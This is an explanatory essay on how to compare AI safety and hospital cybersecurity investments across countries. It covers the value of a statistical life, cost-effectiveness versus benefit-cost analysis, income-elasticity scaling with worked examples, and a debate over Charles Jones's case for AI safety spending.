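# Comparing AI safety investments across countries with different incomes and values of life

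## What is being compared and how lives are valued

Governments, foundations and companies fund work in many countries meant to reduce the risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Suppose a funder has enough money for one of three proposals. A team of AI safety researchers in a rich country wants salaries and computing power. A similar team in a poor country wants the same things and would cost less. A health ministry wants to protect its country's hospitals from criminals who use AI to break into computer systems. To compare the proposals, the funder needs a common unit. It can borrow one from health economics and safety regulation, where analysts have long had to decide how much to pay for a small reduction in the risk of death.

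An AI safety investment is any spending meant to make harm from AI systems less likely or less severe. The most obvious example is technical research, much of it on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as their makers intend. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving says in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Of that sum, $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring and its need for computing power, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The British government spreads smaller sums more widely. Its Alignment Project had over £27 million available in February 2026, including £5.6 million from the AI company OpenAI, and made its first awards to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for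 Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

The same department houses the AI Security Institute, a government safety institute. Its staff evaluate models by testing what they can do and where their safeguards fail. In one evaluation, they found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the hacking ability of closed models that leading companies had released four to seven months earlier.

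Training researchers is another kind of investment. A place on a research fellowship in Cape Town costs about $20,500, nearly half of it for the fellow's stipend, according to *Fund a fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, an appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund. Defences against misuse can be ordinary security measures. In *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety* (2026), ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, urges hospitals to concentrate on multi-factor authentication, an inventory of their equipment, prompt software updates and a plan for responding to incidents. In the American Hospital Association's *FBI Co-deputy Director Andrew Bailey discusses current cyber and physical threats*, Bailey says that attackers have begun to automate reconnaissance and intrusion with AI, and that a successful attack diverts ambulances and delays cancer and cardiac treatment.

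The money for Resolution would pay for roughly 7,800 Cape Town fellows. This compares only the prices of inputs, but a funder wants to know how much risk each purchase removes.

### Expected lives saved

Usually no one can identify the people a safety project saves, even afterwards, so analysts add up small changes in each person's probability of dying. If a project lowers that probability by one in a million for each of a million people, the expected number of deaths falls by one, so the project saves one expected life.

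The same sum works for a catastrophe. Imagine a disaster that would kill all 8 billion people alive, and a project that lowers its probability by one basis point, which is one hundredth of a percentage point, or 0.0001:

8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000 expected lives saved

The basis point here is an absolute change, say from 5 percent to 4.99 percent. If the project cost $100 million, the cost per expected life saved would be $125. If the true reduction were a hundredth of a basis point, the cost per expected life saved would be $12,500. The result depends almost entirely on the size of this reduction, which is very hard to estimate.

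Suppose better hospital defences lower each person's yearly risk of death by one in a million for ten years in a country of 50 million people. They would save an expected 500 lives, and if they cost $100 million, that is $200,000 per life saved.

Measuring both projects in expected lives hides a difference in risk. The hospital programme would probably save about 500 people, if the estimate is right. The catastrophe project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving everybody and otherwise makes no difference. A funder who dislikes long odds may reasonably want to know which kind of project it is paying for. The count of 800,000 also covers only people now alive, not later generations.

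### What the value of a statistical life measures

To set money against an expected life, economists start from what people will give up for their own safety. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year, they pay $10 million between them, and on average one fewer of them dies. That $10 million is their value of a statistical life, or VSL. For a single person, division gives the same answer:

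VSL = willingness to pay ÷ cut in the probability of death = $1,000 ÷ 0.0001 = $10 million

The term "value of a statistical life" (VSL) causes confusion. Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues (2019), in *Reference Case Guidelines for Benefit-Cost Analysis in Global Health and Development*, call the concept "widely misunderstood" and stress that it is not what anyone would pay to save an identified person for certain. The people in the example have not agreed to die for $10 million, and most of them could never raise that sum to escape certain death. *Euthanizing the value of a statistical life* proposes replacing the term with "willingness to swap" other goods for a tiny reduction in the chance of sudden death, but the old name is still in use. At a VSL of $10 million, a one-in-a-million reduction in that chance is worth $10, which sounds much less alarming.

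The VSL is the most that the people a project protects would think worth paying per expected life saved. It doesn't depend on the project's cost, so it is the same whether the project saves an expected life for $5,000 or $50 million.

Kniesner and Viscusi (2019), in *The value of a statistical life*, define the VSL as a "local tradeoff rate" between the risk of death and money, which means it applies to small changes in risk. Health and safety policies often change a person's yearly risk by roughly 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. An AI safety project that lowered risk by one basis point (1 in 10,000) would fall within this range, but one that claimed to lower everyone's risk of death by ten percentage points would not. Multiplying that larger reduction by a $10 million VSL implies that each person would pay $1 million, which few people have. The larger the reduction, the less accurately this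 multiplication predicts what people would pay.

### How economists estimate it

Small reductions in the risk of death are not sold directly, so economists infer their price. Wage studies compare jobs that differ in danger, using statistical methods to separate the effect of risk on pay from the effects of education, industry and other features of the worker and the job. If workers earn $1,000 a year more for each extra 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of being killed, after accounting for those other effects, the implied value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million. The method's great attraction is that it uses choices with real consequences. Robinson and Hammitt (2024), in *Economic Evaluation for Health Priority-Setting*, point out its main weakness, which is that there may be no market good that corresponds to the risk under study. A builder's extra pay covers the danger of dying alone in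 an accident, but it is doubtful that it also captures what the builder would pay to avoid a catastrophe that killed family and strangers too.

Surveys can ask about the exact risk the analyst is interested in. Some ask respondents directly what they would pay, and others have them choose between options with different risks and prices. Robinson and Hammitt warn that respondents never bear the consequences of their answers and may have little reason to think hard about them. Laboratory experiments use real payments, but these are often small.

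Economists can also calculate the value of life from the compensation people require to tolerate extra risk, divided by that risk. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, accepts this method as well as the one based on what people would pay to reduce risk. The two should agree for small changes in risk, but Robinson and Hammitt note that the measured gaps are large and that economists do not understand them well.

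Many countries have few or no studies of the value of a statistical life (VSL), so analysts borrow a figure from elsewhere and adjust it, usually for income. Kniesner and Viscusi estimate the American VSL at around $10 million and say it is generally lower in other countries, because richer people will pay more for the same safety.

Analysts multiply the VSL by the expected number of lives saved. Robinson and colleagues treat this as a shortcut for the stricter method, which is to multiply each person's risk reduction by that person's own VSL and add up the results. The two methods give the same total when people with high and low VSLs get, on average, the same reduction in risk. An equal reduction in everyone's risk from a global catastrophe would meet that condition. Better defences at a chain of private hospitals probably would not, because richer patients would get more of the protection.

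### Cost-effectiveness and benefit-cost analysis

Cost-effectiveness analysis divides a project's cost by its effect to give the cost per expected life saved, without putting a money value on health. For choosing between versions of one project, the useful figure is the extra cost divided by the extra effect. Suppose a basic package of hospital defences costs $20 million and saves 100 expected lives, and a fuller one costs $50 million and saves 130. The fuller package averages about $385,000 per life, but the additional 30 lives cost $1 million each. To decide whether the extra $30 million is worth spending, a funder needs a threshold, a maximum acceptable cost per life.

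Counting lives ignores illness and treats a death at 85 like a death at 20, so health economists often count years instead. The quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, multiplies time by a quality score in which 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead, so five years at 0.8 make four QALYs. Some health states score below zero. The disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, measures losses on a scale from 0 for full health to 1 for a state equivalent to death. If an attack on a hospital delays a patient's treatment and leaves the patient with a condition of weight 0.2 for ten years, the loss is two DALYs. If the patient instead dies 30 years early, the loss is 30 DALYs. QALYs are more common in rich countries and DALYs in global health.

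Benefit-cost analysis converts everything a project changes into money, including stolen records, lost working time and lives, which it values using the value of a statistical life (VSL). If a project is expected to save 500 lives at a cost of $100 million and the VSL is $10 million, the benefits are $5 billion, the net benefit is $4.9 billion and the benefit-cost ratio is 50. The ratio is useful for ranking projects, but Robinson and Hammitt list two defects. It ignores size, so a tiny project can have the same ratio as a huge one. It also depends on whether an effect is classified as a benefit or a lower cost. Suppose a hospital spends $10 million on security, which saves $2 million in repairs and produces $20 million in health benefits. The ratio is 2.2 if the repair savings count as a benefit and 2.5 if they count as a lower cost. The net benefit is $12 million either way.

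Robinson and colleagues usually prefer cost-effectiveness analysis for dividing up a fixed health budget, and often prefer benefit-cost analysis for setting the budget's size or comparing spending across sectors. Using cost-effectiveness analysis still puts a monetary value on life, because a funder who pays $200,000 per expected life saved implicitly values that life at $200,000 or more.

### Four ways a country enters the comparison

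When someone calls an AI safety project good value "in" a country, the phrase can refer to the place where the money is spent, to the payer, to the people whose risk falls, or to the people whose income sets the value of a life. These can be four different countries. The opening proposals sort out like this:

| Proposal | Where the money is spent | Who pays | Whose risk falls | Whose income might set the VSL |
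|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research team in a rich country | Rich country | Any funder | Everyone, if the research works as hoped | People everywhere |
| Research team in a poor country | Poor country | Any funder, often a foreign one | Everyone, if the research works as hoped | People everywhere |
| Hospital defences | Mostly the hospitals' country | Its government or a donor | Mainly that country's patients | That country's people, or a common value for all |

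The Cape Town fellowship is a real example of the split. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes a programme that South African organisations helped run, with money from the foundation and other international funders. Any gain in safety from the fellows' research might also reach people outside South Africa and the funders' countries.

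Many apparent disagreements come from mixing up these columns. Suppose the rich-country team costs $10 million, the poor-country team costs $4 million, and each lowers the risk of the 8-billion-death catastrophe by one ten-thousandth of a basis point. Each team saves 80 expected lives, at $125,000 per life for the rich-country team and $50,000 for the poor-country team. If an analyst uses a VSL of $10 million for the rich-country team and $500,000 for the poor-country team, their benefit-cost ratios are 80 and 10, and the cheaper team looks eight times worse. But both teams protect the same people, and the analyst has based the VSL on where the researchers work. With any single set of values for the people protected, the poor-country team's ratio is 2.5 times as high as the rich-country team's.

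In the hospital case, by contrast, the people at risk live in one country, and their income affects what they would pay to reduce that risk. Whether a donor should use that lower figure is disputed, and distinguishing between the cases does not settle the question.

Analysts must also decide who has standing, meaning whose gains and losses count. A national agency may leave out foreigners even when its project protects them. Robinson, Hammitt and Wong (2024), in *Guidelines for Consistent and Comparable Economic Evaluation to Support Prioritization*, propose including significant effects beyond the target country's borders and reporting national and international results separately.

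Standing also determines whose costs count. Suppose hospital defences cost $20 million, of which a foreign donor pays $18 million and the ministry $2 million, and the health gains are worth $40 million. The benefit-cost ratio is 20 if the ministry counts only its own country's money, and 2 if it counts everyone's. Robinson and Hammitt observe that a donor-funded project may cost the target population little or nothing in the short run, but that a donor may still want to know who would bear the cost if the country paid for the project itself.

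## When different ranking rules give different answers

Once a funder has settled whose lives and whose costs to count, it still has to put the projects in order. It could use any of three rules, all of which start from a project's cost, C, and the expected lives it saves, L:

- The cost rule puts the lowest cost per expected life saved first: C ÷ L.
- The common-value rule puts the highest benefit-cost ratio first, with one VSL, V, for everybody: (V × L) ÷ C.
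- The income-scaled rule also puts the highest ratio first, but replaces V with V × (income of the people protected ÷ reference income)^ε.

The reference income is the income of the country that V comes from, and ε is the income elasticity, the percentage by which the VSL changes when income changes by one percent. People with half the reference income have half the reference country's VSL at an elasticity of 1, and about 35 percent of it at 1.5. *The Economic Value Associated with Avoidable Mortality*, a World Bank chapter by Verguet, Bolongaita and colleagues, uses this formula with the United States as the reference country.

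When lives are the only benefit, the cost rule and the common-value rule always give the same order. The common-value ratio is just V divided by the cost per life:

(V × L) ÷ C = V ÷ (C ÷ L)

Since V is the same for every project, a lower cost per life always means a higher ratio, and changing V doesn't change the ranking. Two analysts who value a life at $1 million and $10 million will rank the projects in the same order, though they may disagree on how many are worth funding.

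The cost rule and the common-value rule can disagree when projects have benefits besides saving lives. Suppose two hospital security projects each cost $10 million. The first saves ten expected lives. The second saves nine and also prevents $30 million of losses from stolen records and cancelled operations. The cost rule favours the first project because it saves more lives for the same money. With a VSL of $10 million, the common-value rule favours the second, because its benefits are worth $120 million and the first project's are worth $100 million. The main reason to value lives in money is to be able to compare them with other benefits in this way.

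Under the income-scaled rule, the VSL can differ between projects, so it no longer cancels out of the comparison. It still cancels out if the projects protect the same people, as the rich-country and poor-country research teams do. The ranking can change only when the incomes of the people protected differ between projects.

### Two projects and a break-even elasticity

Project A saves lives for $5,000 each in a country where income is one hundredth of the reference level. Project B saves lives for $2 million each in the reference country, where the VSL is $10 million. A might be basic computer security for clinics, and B a more elaborate version for hospitals.

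| How the analyst values lives | VSL for people in A | Ratio for A | Ratio for B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common value | $10 million | 2,000 | 5 | A |
| Scaled, elasticity 1 | $100,000 | 20 | 5 | A |
| Scaled, elasticity 1.2 | about $40,000 | about 8 | 5 | A |
| Scaled, elasticity 1.5 | $10,000 | 2 | 5 | B |

The projects are the same in every row. A funder who followed the bottom row and moved $2 million from A to B would give up 400 expected lives to save one.

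Whether that is a mistake depends partly on whose money it is. If the people in A's country pay for A, a ratio of 2 means they get protection worth twice what it costs them, and B's ratio doesn't matter to them. But if a donor has one budget for both A and B, ranking B first means treating a dollar's worth of safety for someone on the reference income as equal to a dollar's worth for someone a hundred times poorer, which many people would reject.

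The elasticity at which A and B tie is easy to find. Set the two ratios equal:

$10 million × (1/100)^ε ÷ $5,000 = $10 million ÷ $2 million

The $10 million cancels, which leaves 100^ε = 400. Taking logarithms gives:

ε = ln 400 ÷ ln 100 = 5.99 ÷ 4.61 ≈ 1.30

The break-even elasticity for any two projects is the log of the cost ratio divided by the log of the income ratio. Saving a life costs 400 times less in A's country, so A ranks higher as long as scaling by income divides the value of a life there by less than 400. An elasticity of 1 divides it by 100, and an elasticity of 1.5 divides it by 1,000. At 1.30, the divisor is 400 and the two projects tie. The VSL in the reference country doesn't affect this result because it cancels out of the equation.

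HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's manual for appraising public spending, calls a figure like this a switching value, the point at which an uncertain assumption changes the decision. It requires analysts to calculate switching values for their preferred option. Here, the funder only needs to know whether the elasticity is above or below 1.30, but the figures in use fall on both sides. Verguet and colleagues use 1.2 for countries poorer than the United States and also test 1.0 and 1.5, so A ranks first under their main figure and B ranks first under their upper one. They also never let a country's VSL fall below 20 times its income per person. If the reference income is $62,500, that floor raises A's ratio at an elasticity of 1.5 from 2 to 2.5, which is still behind B.

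The break-even elasticity depends heavily on local income and the cost per life saved. If income in A's country were one twentieth of the reference level instead of one hundredth, the break-even elasticity would be 2, and B would rank first only at an elasticity higher than any in the table. If A cost $50,000 per life instead of $5,000, the break-even would fall to 0.8, and B would rank first even at an elasticity of 1. At that elasticity, the rule ranks projects by how many years of local income it costs to save a life. With the original figures and a reference income of $62,500, A costs 8 years of local income per life and B costs 32.

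When two projects cost about the same per life saved, a modest difference in income can reverse their ranking. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2021, last updated November 2025) made two grants in March 2024 for the same malaria medicine programme. It estimated a cost of around $3,500 per life saved in Borno, Nigeria, and $6,500 in Togo, which is 1.86 times as much. At an elasticity of 1, an analyst would rank the Togo grant first if incomes there were more than 1.86 times those in Borno. At an elasticity of 1.5, they would only need to be more than 1.51 times as high.

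### Ratio or net benefit

All three rules ignore a project's size, but net benefit does not:

net benefit = (V × L) − C = C × (benefit-cost ratio − 1)

Ranking by net benefit can put a large project with a mediocre benefit-cost ratio above a small one with an excellent ratio, because net benefit depends on a project's size as well as its ratio. Suppose Project A can use only $1 million, which would save 200 lives, while Project B can use $1 billion and save 500. With a common VSL of $10 million, A's net benefit is just under $2 billion and B's is $4 billion. B ranks first even without any scaling by income, though it costs a thousand times as much as A and saves two and a half times as many lives.

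The choice between net present value (NPV, the net benefit after discounting) and the benefit-cost ratio (BCR) depends on the budget. *322. NPV versus BCR part 1*, a post on the economist David Pannell's blog, sets out the rules for separate projects. A funder with no budget limit should fund every project with a positive NPV. These are the same projects that have a BCR above 1, so the two measures agree and no ranking is needed. A funder with a fixed budget should start with the project with the highest BCR and work down until the money runs out.

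Suppose a funder with a fixed budget of $100 million can choose between one large project and four small ones. The large project would use the whole budget and produce benefits of $500 million, for a net benefit of $400 million. Each small project would cost $25 million and produce benefits of $250 million, for a net benefit of $225 million. Ranking projects by their individual net benefits would put the large one first, but the four small ones together would cost the same and have a net benefit of $900 million.

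Pannell adds that ranking by ratio can leave money unspent when the funder must pay for a project in full or not at all. Suppose the same $100 million could go to a $60 million project with a ratio of 6 or to two $50 million projects with ratios of 5. Funding the project with the highest ratio gives a net benefit of $300 million and leaves $40 million unspent, while the other two together give $400 million. Pannell thinks this is usually a minor problem that some trial and error will solve. That is probably right for a foundation making hundreds of small grants, but less so for one considering a few very large ones.

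Choosing between versions of the same project needs more care, because the funder can pick only one. Pannell Discussions' *325. Ranking projects based on cost-effectiveness* warns that ranking versions by cost-effectiveness "can be highly misleading". Of the two hospital packages from earlier, the basic one costs $20 million and saves 100 lives, and the fuller one costs $50 million and saves 130. At a VSL of $10 million, the basic package has the better benefit-cost ratio, 50 against 26, but the fuller one has the higher net benefit, $1.25 billion against $980 million. The extra $30 million buys another $300 million of benefits, so a funder with no budget limit should take the fuller package. If the budget is fixed and the $30 million could fund something else with a ratio of 20, the funder should take the basic one.

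At a VSL of $500,000, however, the net benefit is $30 million for the basic package and $15 million for the fuller one, so their order reverses. When lives are the only benefit, changing V can alter a ranking by net benefit but never a ranking by ratio. A ministry choosing how much protection to buy therefore has to take a position on the value of a life, even if everyone the project protects has the same income.

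A reader of Pannell's first post pointed out that net benefit also works with a fixed budget if the analyst values each budget dollar at its shadow price, which reflects how scarce the money is. In the $100 million example, suppose each budget dollar counts as $8, roughly what it could earn elsewhere. Each small project then has a net benefit of $50 million and the large one has a net loss of $300 million, which gives the same answer as ranking by ratio.

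Only money from the limited pool belongs in a ratio's denominator, and everything else belongs in the numerator. This rule determines where the analyst should put the hospital's repair savings. The ratio is 2.5 if the savings return to the security budget and 2.2 if they go to an insurer. Pannell calls it a myth that ratios are easy to manipulate. HM Treasury's return on public sector cost follows nearly the same principle. It subtracts costs outside the public sector from the benefits and divides the rest by the cost to the public sector.

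Guidance differs partly because institutions face different limits. The think tank Copenhagen Consensus prefers the benefit-cost ratio in its *Methodological Guidelines*, because governments in developing countries find it hard to raise more money and so work with a roughly fixed budget. In the United States, a 1993 executive order, quoted in the White House budget office's *Circular A-4* (2023), tells agencies to choose the approach that maximises net benefits unless a statute requires something else. The Trump administration has since rescinded that circular and reinstated the 2003 version, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis Under the Trump Administration* (2025). The 1993 order remains in force, though Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* describes policies that substantially change how agencies apply it, including a requirement to repeal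 ten existing rules for each new one.

Net benefit suits regulators because other people bear most of the cost of a safety rule. A government deciding how strict to make a testing requirement for AI developers has no fixed budget to divide, and it should not choose the mildest version just because that version has the best benefit-cost ratio. A foundation with a fixed yearly budget for AI safety grants should rank them by benefit-cost ratio. If the grants all protect the same people, ranking them by cost per life saved is enough.

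HM Treasury says summary measures like the ratio should be used only to compare options for meeting the same objective, which would rule out many of these comparisons. A British ministry that followed this rule could use ratios to choose between two hospital packages, but probably not between hospital security and alignment research.

### A $10 million value against a $5,000 cost

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (March 2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones used the VSL to argue for far more spending on AI safety. He reasons that if American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That October, a user called Impatient_Longtermist summarised the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. The post was titled *AI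 safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, meaning more than three orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1,000.

Another user, Midtermist12, objected that charities recommended by GiveWell save a life for about $5,000, "roughly 2,000 times cheaper per life saved". By that logic, the same money would save far more lives if spent on global health, and with near-certainty.

The comparison doesn't work as it stands because it sets a value ($10 million) against a cost ($5,000). Dividing the value by the cost gives 2,000, which is the benefit-cost ratio, at the American VSL, of a programme that saves a life for $5,000. Project A has the same ratio in the common-value row. The ratio measures how cost-effective the health charities are and doesn't measure anything about AI safety.

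The short version of the argument leaves out what AI safety work costs per expected life saved. Jones does make assumptions about this and says the willingness to pay has to be multiplied by the effectiveness of the spending. Another commenter in the thread asked how much risk reduction a dollar buys, adding that a sudden influx of badly directed money could even increase the risk. To match health charities that save a life for $5,000, a $100 million project would have to save 20,000 expected lives. With 8 billion people at risk, that means cutting the probability that everyone dies by one fortieth of a basis point. A project that cuts it by more would save more expected lives per dollar than the charities, and this comparison doesn't require a VSL.

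The economist Judith Chevalier (2025) compares the cost and value of asteroid defence in *Existential AI risk*, a response to Jones. She estimates that the United States spent at most about $3 billion to lower the ten-year probability of an asteroid wiping out its population by 1.2 in 100,000. With 340 million Americans, that is around 4,000 expected lives saved, at about $0.75 million each. She compares this with the $7.5 million that Jones's method would put on a life over the same period. Chevalier says the inputs are rough guesses, but if they are right, asteroid defence is worth about ten times its cost.

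It also costs about 150 times as much per life as GiveWell's charities, at least when only American lives count. Midtermist12 is right that a project can be worth much more than it costs and still be a poor use of money if something far cheaper would save more people. Anyone with a fixed budget who cares equally about lives everywhere should compare costs per life, and would not be persuaded that AI safety passes a cost-benefit test that values a life at $10 million.

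The objection gets stronger if a government does everything Jones recommends. In his model, a country keeps spending until the last dollar buys exactly a dollar's worth of safety. At that point, the cost of saving the last expected American life equals the value placed on it, which is millions of dollars. If that value is $7.5 million and the spending protects all 8 billion people equally, the last dollars would save lives worldwide at roughly $320,000 each, still more than 60 times the $5,000 figure. The first dollars might save lives for far less, but the comparison with the health charities is fair for the last ones.

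Impatient_Longtermist agreed with the objection but thought it missed Jones's purpose. On this reading, Jones uses policymakers' standard VSL, counts only American lives and looks only 20 years ahead because he wants to persuade them. This defence is reasonable. If the money would otherwise go to road safety at several million dollars per American life saved, the cost of saving a life in Borno is not the relevant comparison, whether or not the government is right to leave foreigners out. *The value of a statistical life is not a good metric*, another post on the forum, makes the broader objection that people cite the VSL in debates about human extinction although governments use it only in particular circumstances, and not consistently even then.

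Charities also could not keep saving lives for $5,000 each at the scale of spending Jones discusses, which is at least $290 billion a year by Impatient_Longtermist's reckoning. At that price, the money would save 58 million people, close to the number who die of all causes worldwide in a year. GiveWell illustrates the problem with a made-up example in which the first $1 million of malaria nets goes to the worst-affected areas and saves 200 lives at $5,000 each, while the next $2 million goes to areas with less malaria and saves 250 at $8,000 each. It expects its own grants to become less cost-effective over time, perhaps quickly if its funding grows fast.

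## Scaling the value of a statistical life between countries

Project A ranks ahead of Project B only if the income elasticity is below 1.30, so a funder who scales by income needs to know how well economists can measure it. The income-scaled rule's formula, written for a pair of countries, is:

target VSL = reference VSL × (target income ÷ reference income)^ε

Economists call this a benefit transfer, because they take a value from one population and apply it to another. The analyst must choose a reference VSL, a measure of income and the elasticity, ε. When the two countries' incomes differ greatly, the choice of elasticity usually matters most.

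Suppose the reference country has an income of $62,500 per person and a VSL of $10 million, and the target is a low-income country with an income of $1,250 per person, one fiftieth as much.

| Elasticity | VSL in the low-income country | Payment for a 1-in-10,000 cut in risk | Share of a year's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | about $956,000 | $96 | 7.7 percent |
| 1 | $200,000 | $20 | 1.6 percent |
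| 1.5 | about $28,000 | $2.83 | 0.2 percent |

The hospital programme from the first section costs $200,000 per expected life saved. If it protected people in this country, its benefit-cost ratio would be 4.8 at an elasticity of 0.6, exactly 1 at an elasticity of 1, and 0.14 at an elasticity of 1.5.

At an elasticity of 1, people in both countries would give up the same share of their income for the same safety. Below 1, poorer people would give up a larger share, and above 1 a smaller one. Analysts often express this as a multiple of income:

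target VSL ÷ target income = (reference VSL ÷ reference income) × (target income ÷ reference income)^(ε − 1)

In the example, the VSL in the reference country is 160 times income there. The VSL in the poor country is also 160 times local income if the elasticity is 1, but about 23 times (160 ÷ √50) if the elasticity is 1.5.

Some scaling is hard to avoid if the VSL is supposed to describe what people would pay. *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life* (Hammitt and Robinson, 2011) illustrates the problem by applying an American VSL of $6.3 million unchanged to someone on the average income in Sub-Saharan Africa in 2007, about $1,900. That person would have to be willing to pay $630, a third of a year's income, for a 1-in-10,000 cut in the risk of death, while still needing food, shelter and basic health care. Many of those purchases would also do more for survival per dollar.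 This argument from household budgets doesn't settle whether scaling is fair.

### Estimates of the elasticity

Hammitt and Robinson reviewed evidence that seemed inconsistent. Surveys that compared richer and poorer people within a single rich country found income elasticities of about 0.1 to 0.4. Studies that followed one country over time found much higher elasticities, of 2 to 3 in Taiwan between 1982 and 1997, when income per person grew about two and a half times, and 1.5 to 1.7 in the United States between 1940 and 1980. A comparison of Mexico with the United States implied 1.4 to 2.0. Two surveys in China found elasticities of at most 0.2 and about 1.4.

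Their explanation is that the elasticity falls as people get richer. A study of American workers supports this, having found an elasticity of 2.24 near the bottom of the wage distribution and 1.23 near the top. On this view, an analyst could consistently use an elasticity of 0.5 to update the American VSL for a few years of growth and one above 1 to estimate Uganda's VSL from it. Hammitt and Robinson add that attitudes to risk may have changed as Taiwan and the United States grew richer, in which case income alone would not explain the higher figures.

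Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, used the same method to estimate the income elasticity of the VSL inside and outside the United States. They gathered 953 VSL estimates from 68 wage studies, with 763 estimates from the United States and 190 from 13 other countries. The elasticity is the slope of the line they fitted between the logarithm of the VSL and the logarithm of the workers' average income. They gave each study its own baseline so that a study with high estimates throughout would not distort the slope.

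Missing results can bias this method. Chance sometimes produces a wage study in which dangerous jobs pay less, which implies a negative VSL, and researchers and journals tend not to publish such results or others that look too low. Viscusi and Masterman also had to drop 72 negative estimates because negative numbers have no logarithm. To correct for the missing results, they added each estimate's standard error, a measure of its imprecision, to the analysis. Imprecise estimates should fall above and below the true value about equally often. If most of them are too high, low ones are probably missing, and the correction removes the excess.

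With the correction, the elasticity was 0.52 in the United States and 1.10 elsewhere. Across their methods, Viscusi and Masterman estimated it at 0.5 to 0.7 in the United States and just above 1 in other countries. They could not distinguish the estimate for other countries from 1, so they used 1 to transfer values between countries.

That evidence is thin for very poor countries. Of the 13 countries outside the United States, only India and Pakistan were not high-income, and none was among the poorest. Because each study has its own baseline, the slope comes from income differences among estimates within the same study, which usually covers workers in one country. Using that slope to scale the US value to Burundi, where income per person was about one two-hundredth as high, assumes that the pattern within countries also holds between them.

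Viscusi and Masterman chose an American starting value of $9.6 million because the United States counts every death at work, while data elsewhere are often incomplete. They also distrust many foreign estimates. The foreign estimates in their sample average $15.6 million, compared with $13.0 million for the American ones, although the foreign workers earned about 30 percent less. Viscusi and Masterman attribute this partly to researchers abroad using American results to judge whether their own are reasonable.

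Using World Bank income groups and 2015 incomes, they calculated these average VSLs:

| Elasticity | Low-income countries | Lower-middle-income | Upper-middle-income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | $931,000 | $1.9 million | $3.3 million |
| 1.0 | $107,000 | $420,000 | $1.2 million |
| 2.0 | $1,000 | $18,000 | $157,000 |

The choice of elasticity has little effect on the average for high-income countries, which is $6.4 million at an elasticity of 1 and $7.8 million at 0.52. For single countries, an elasticity of 1 gives values from $45,000 in Burundi to $18.3 million in Bermuda. The bottom row is based on the finding that the elasticity was above 2 among the lowest VSLs in the sample and about 0.35 among the highest. This fits the idea that the elasticity falls as income rises, though a more direct test found no significant evidence of such a pattern.

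Surveys cover more middle-income countries than wage studies do. Masterman and Viscusi (2018), in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, analysed 1,145 survey estimates from 27 countries. The average income elasticity was about 1.05, or roughly 0.7 after adjusting for respondents' age and the kind and size of the risk. The elasticity was again higher for lower VSLs, at about 1.0 below $2 million and 0.55 above, or 0.85 above in the version they think best for transfers between countries. Even this sample included no estimates from low-income countries.

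An analyst can apply the two elasticities in sequence. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe, 2019) gives the dividing line for transfers as an income of $8,809 per person. An elasticity of 0.85 reduces the American value of $9.6 million, at an income of $55,980, to about $2 million at the line. Below the line, an elasticity of 1 reduces it to about $254,000 for a country with an income of $1,120. This is a third more than the $192,000 that an elasticity of 1 would give throughout.

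Masterman and Viscusi also found that the VSL was lower in surveys that offered larger cuts in risk. The average cut was about 3.5 in 1,000, far above the typical job risk of 1 in 10,000, and each 1 percent increase in the cut was associated with a VSL about 0.4 percent lower. If that pattern held over a wide range, a cut ten times as large would come with a VSL about 60 percent lower. This supports the earlier warning against applying a wage-based VSL to a large cut in catastrophic risk.

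### A floor under the VSL

In the bottom row of the table, the average person in a low-income country has a VSL of $1,000 and an income of about $620 a year. Hammitt and Robinson argue that a VSL this low can't be right, because people who die lose at least everything they would have consumed. They use a simple model of one period of life:

VSL = u(c) ÷ (p × u′(c))

Here p is the probability of surviving the period, u(c) is the satisfaction from surviving and consuming c dollars' worth of goods, and u′(c) is the extra satisfaction from one more dollar. Death counts as zero satisfaction. Economists normally assume that each extra dollar adds less satisfaction than the one before, so the average satisfaction per dollar, u(c) ÷ c, is greater than u′(c). Rearranging, u(c) ÷ u′(c) is greater than c. Since p can't exceed 1, the VSL is also greater than c. For instance, if satisfaction is the square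 root of consumption, the VSL is at least twice consumption.

The argument assumes that being alive with almost nothing is no worse than being dead. Hammitt and Robinson mention that other work allows for lives worse than death, but they leave this possibility out of their check.

For each country, they took a person at half of life expectancy, assumed a constant income for the remaining years, and discounted it at 3 percent a year. They did the same for consumption. They then scaled the American VSL of $6.3 million to each country. Some of their results, in 2007 dollars adjusted for local prices, are:

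| Country | Future income | Future consumption | VSL at elasticity 1 | VSL at 1.5 | VSL at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | $126,500 | $43,800 | $737,900 | $252,500 | $86,400 |
| India | $64,300 | $36,200 | $376,500 | $92,000 | $22,500 |
| Kenya | $35,400 | $29,400 | $211,600 | $38,800 | $7,100 |
| Uganda | $20,500 | $19,300 | $126,400 | $17,900 | $2,500 |
| Liberia | $6,800 | $6,500 | $39,800 | $3,200 | $300 |

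With an elasticity of 1, the scaled VSL never falls below future income or consumption. At 1.5, the VSLs for Uganda and Liberia fall below both. At 2, those for India and Kenya do too, and China's falls below future income. Hammitt and Robinson recommend a lower bound: when the scaled VSL is less than future income or consumption, analysts should test what happens if they use the larger figure instead.

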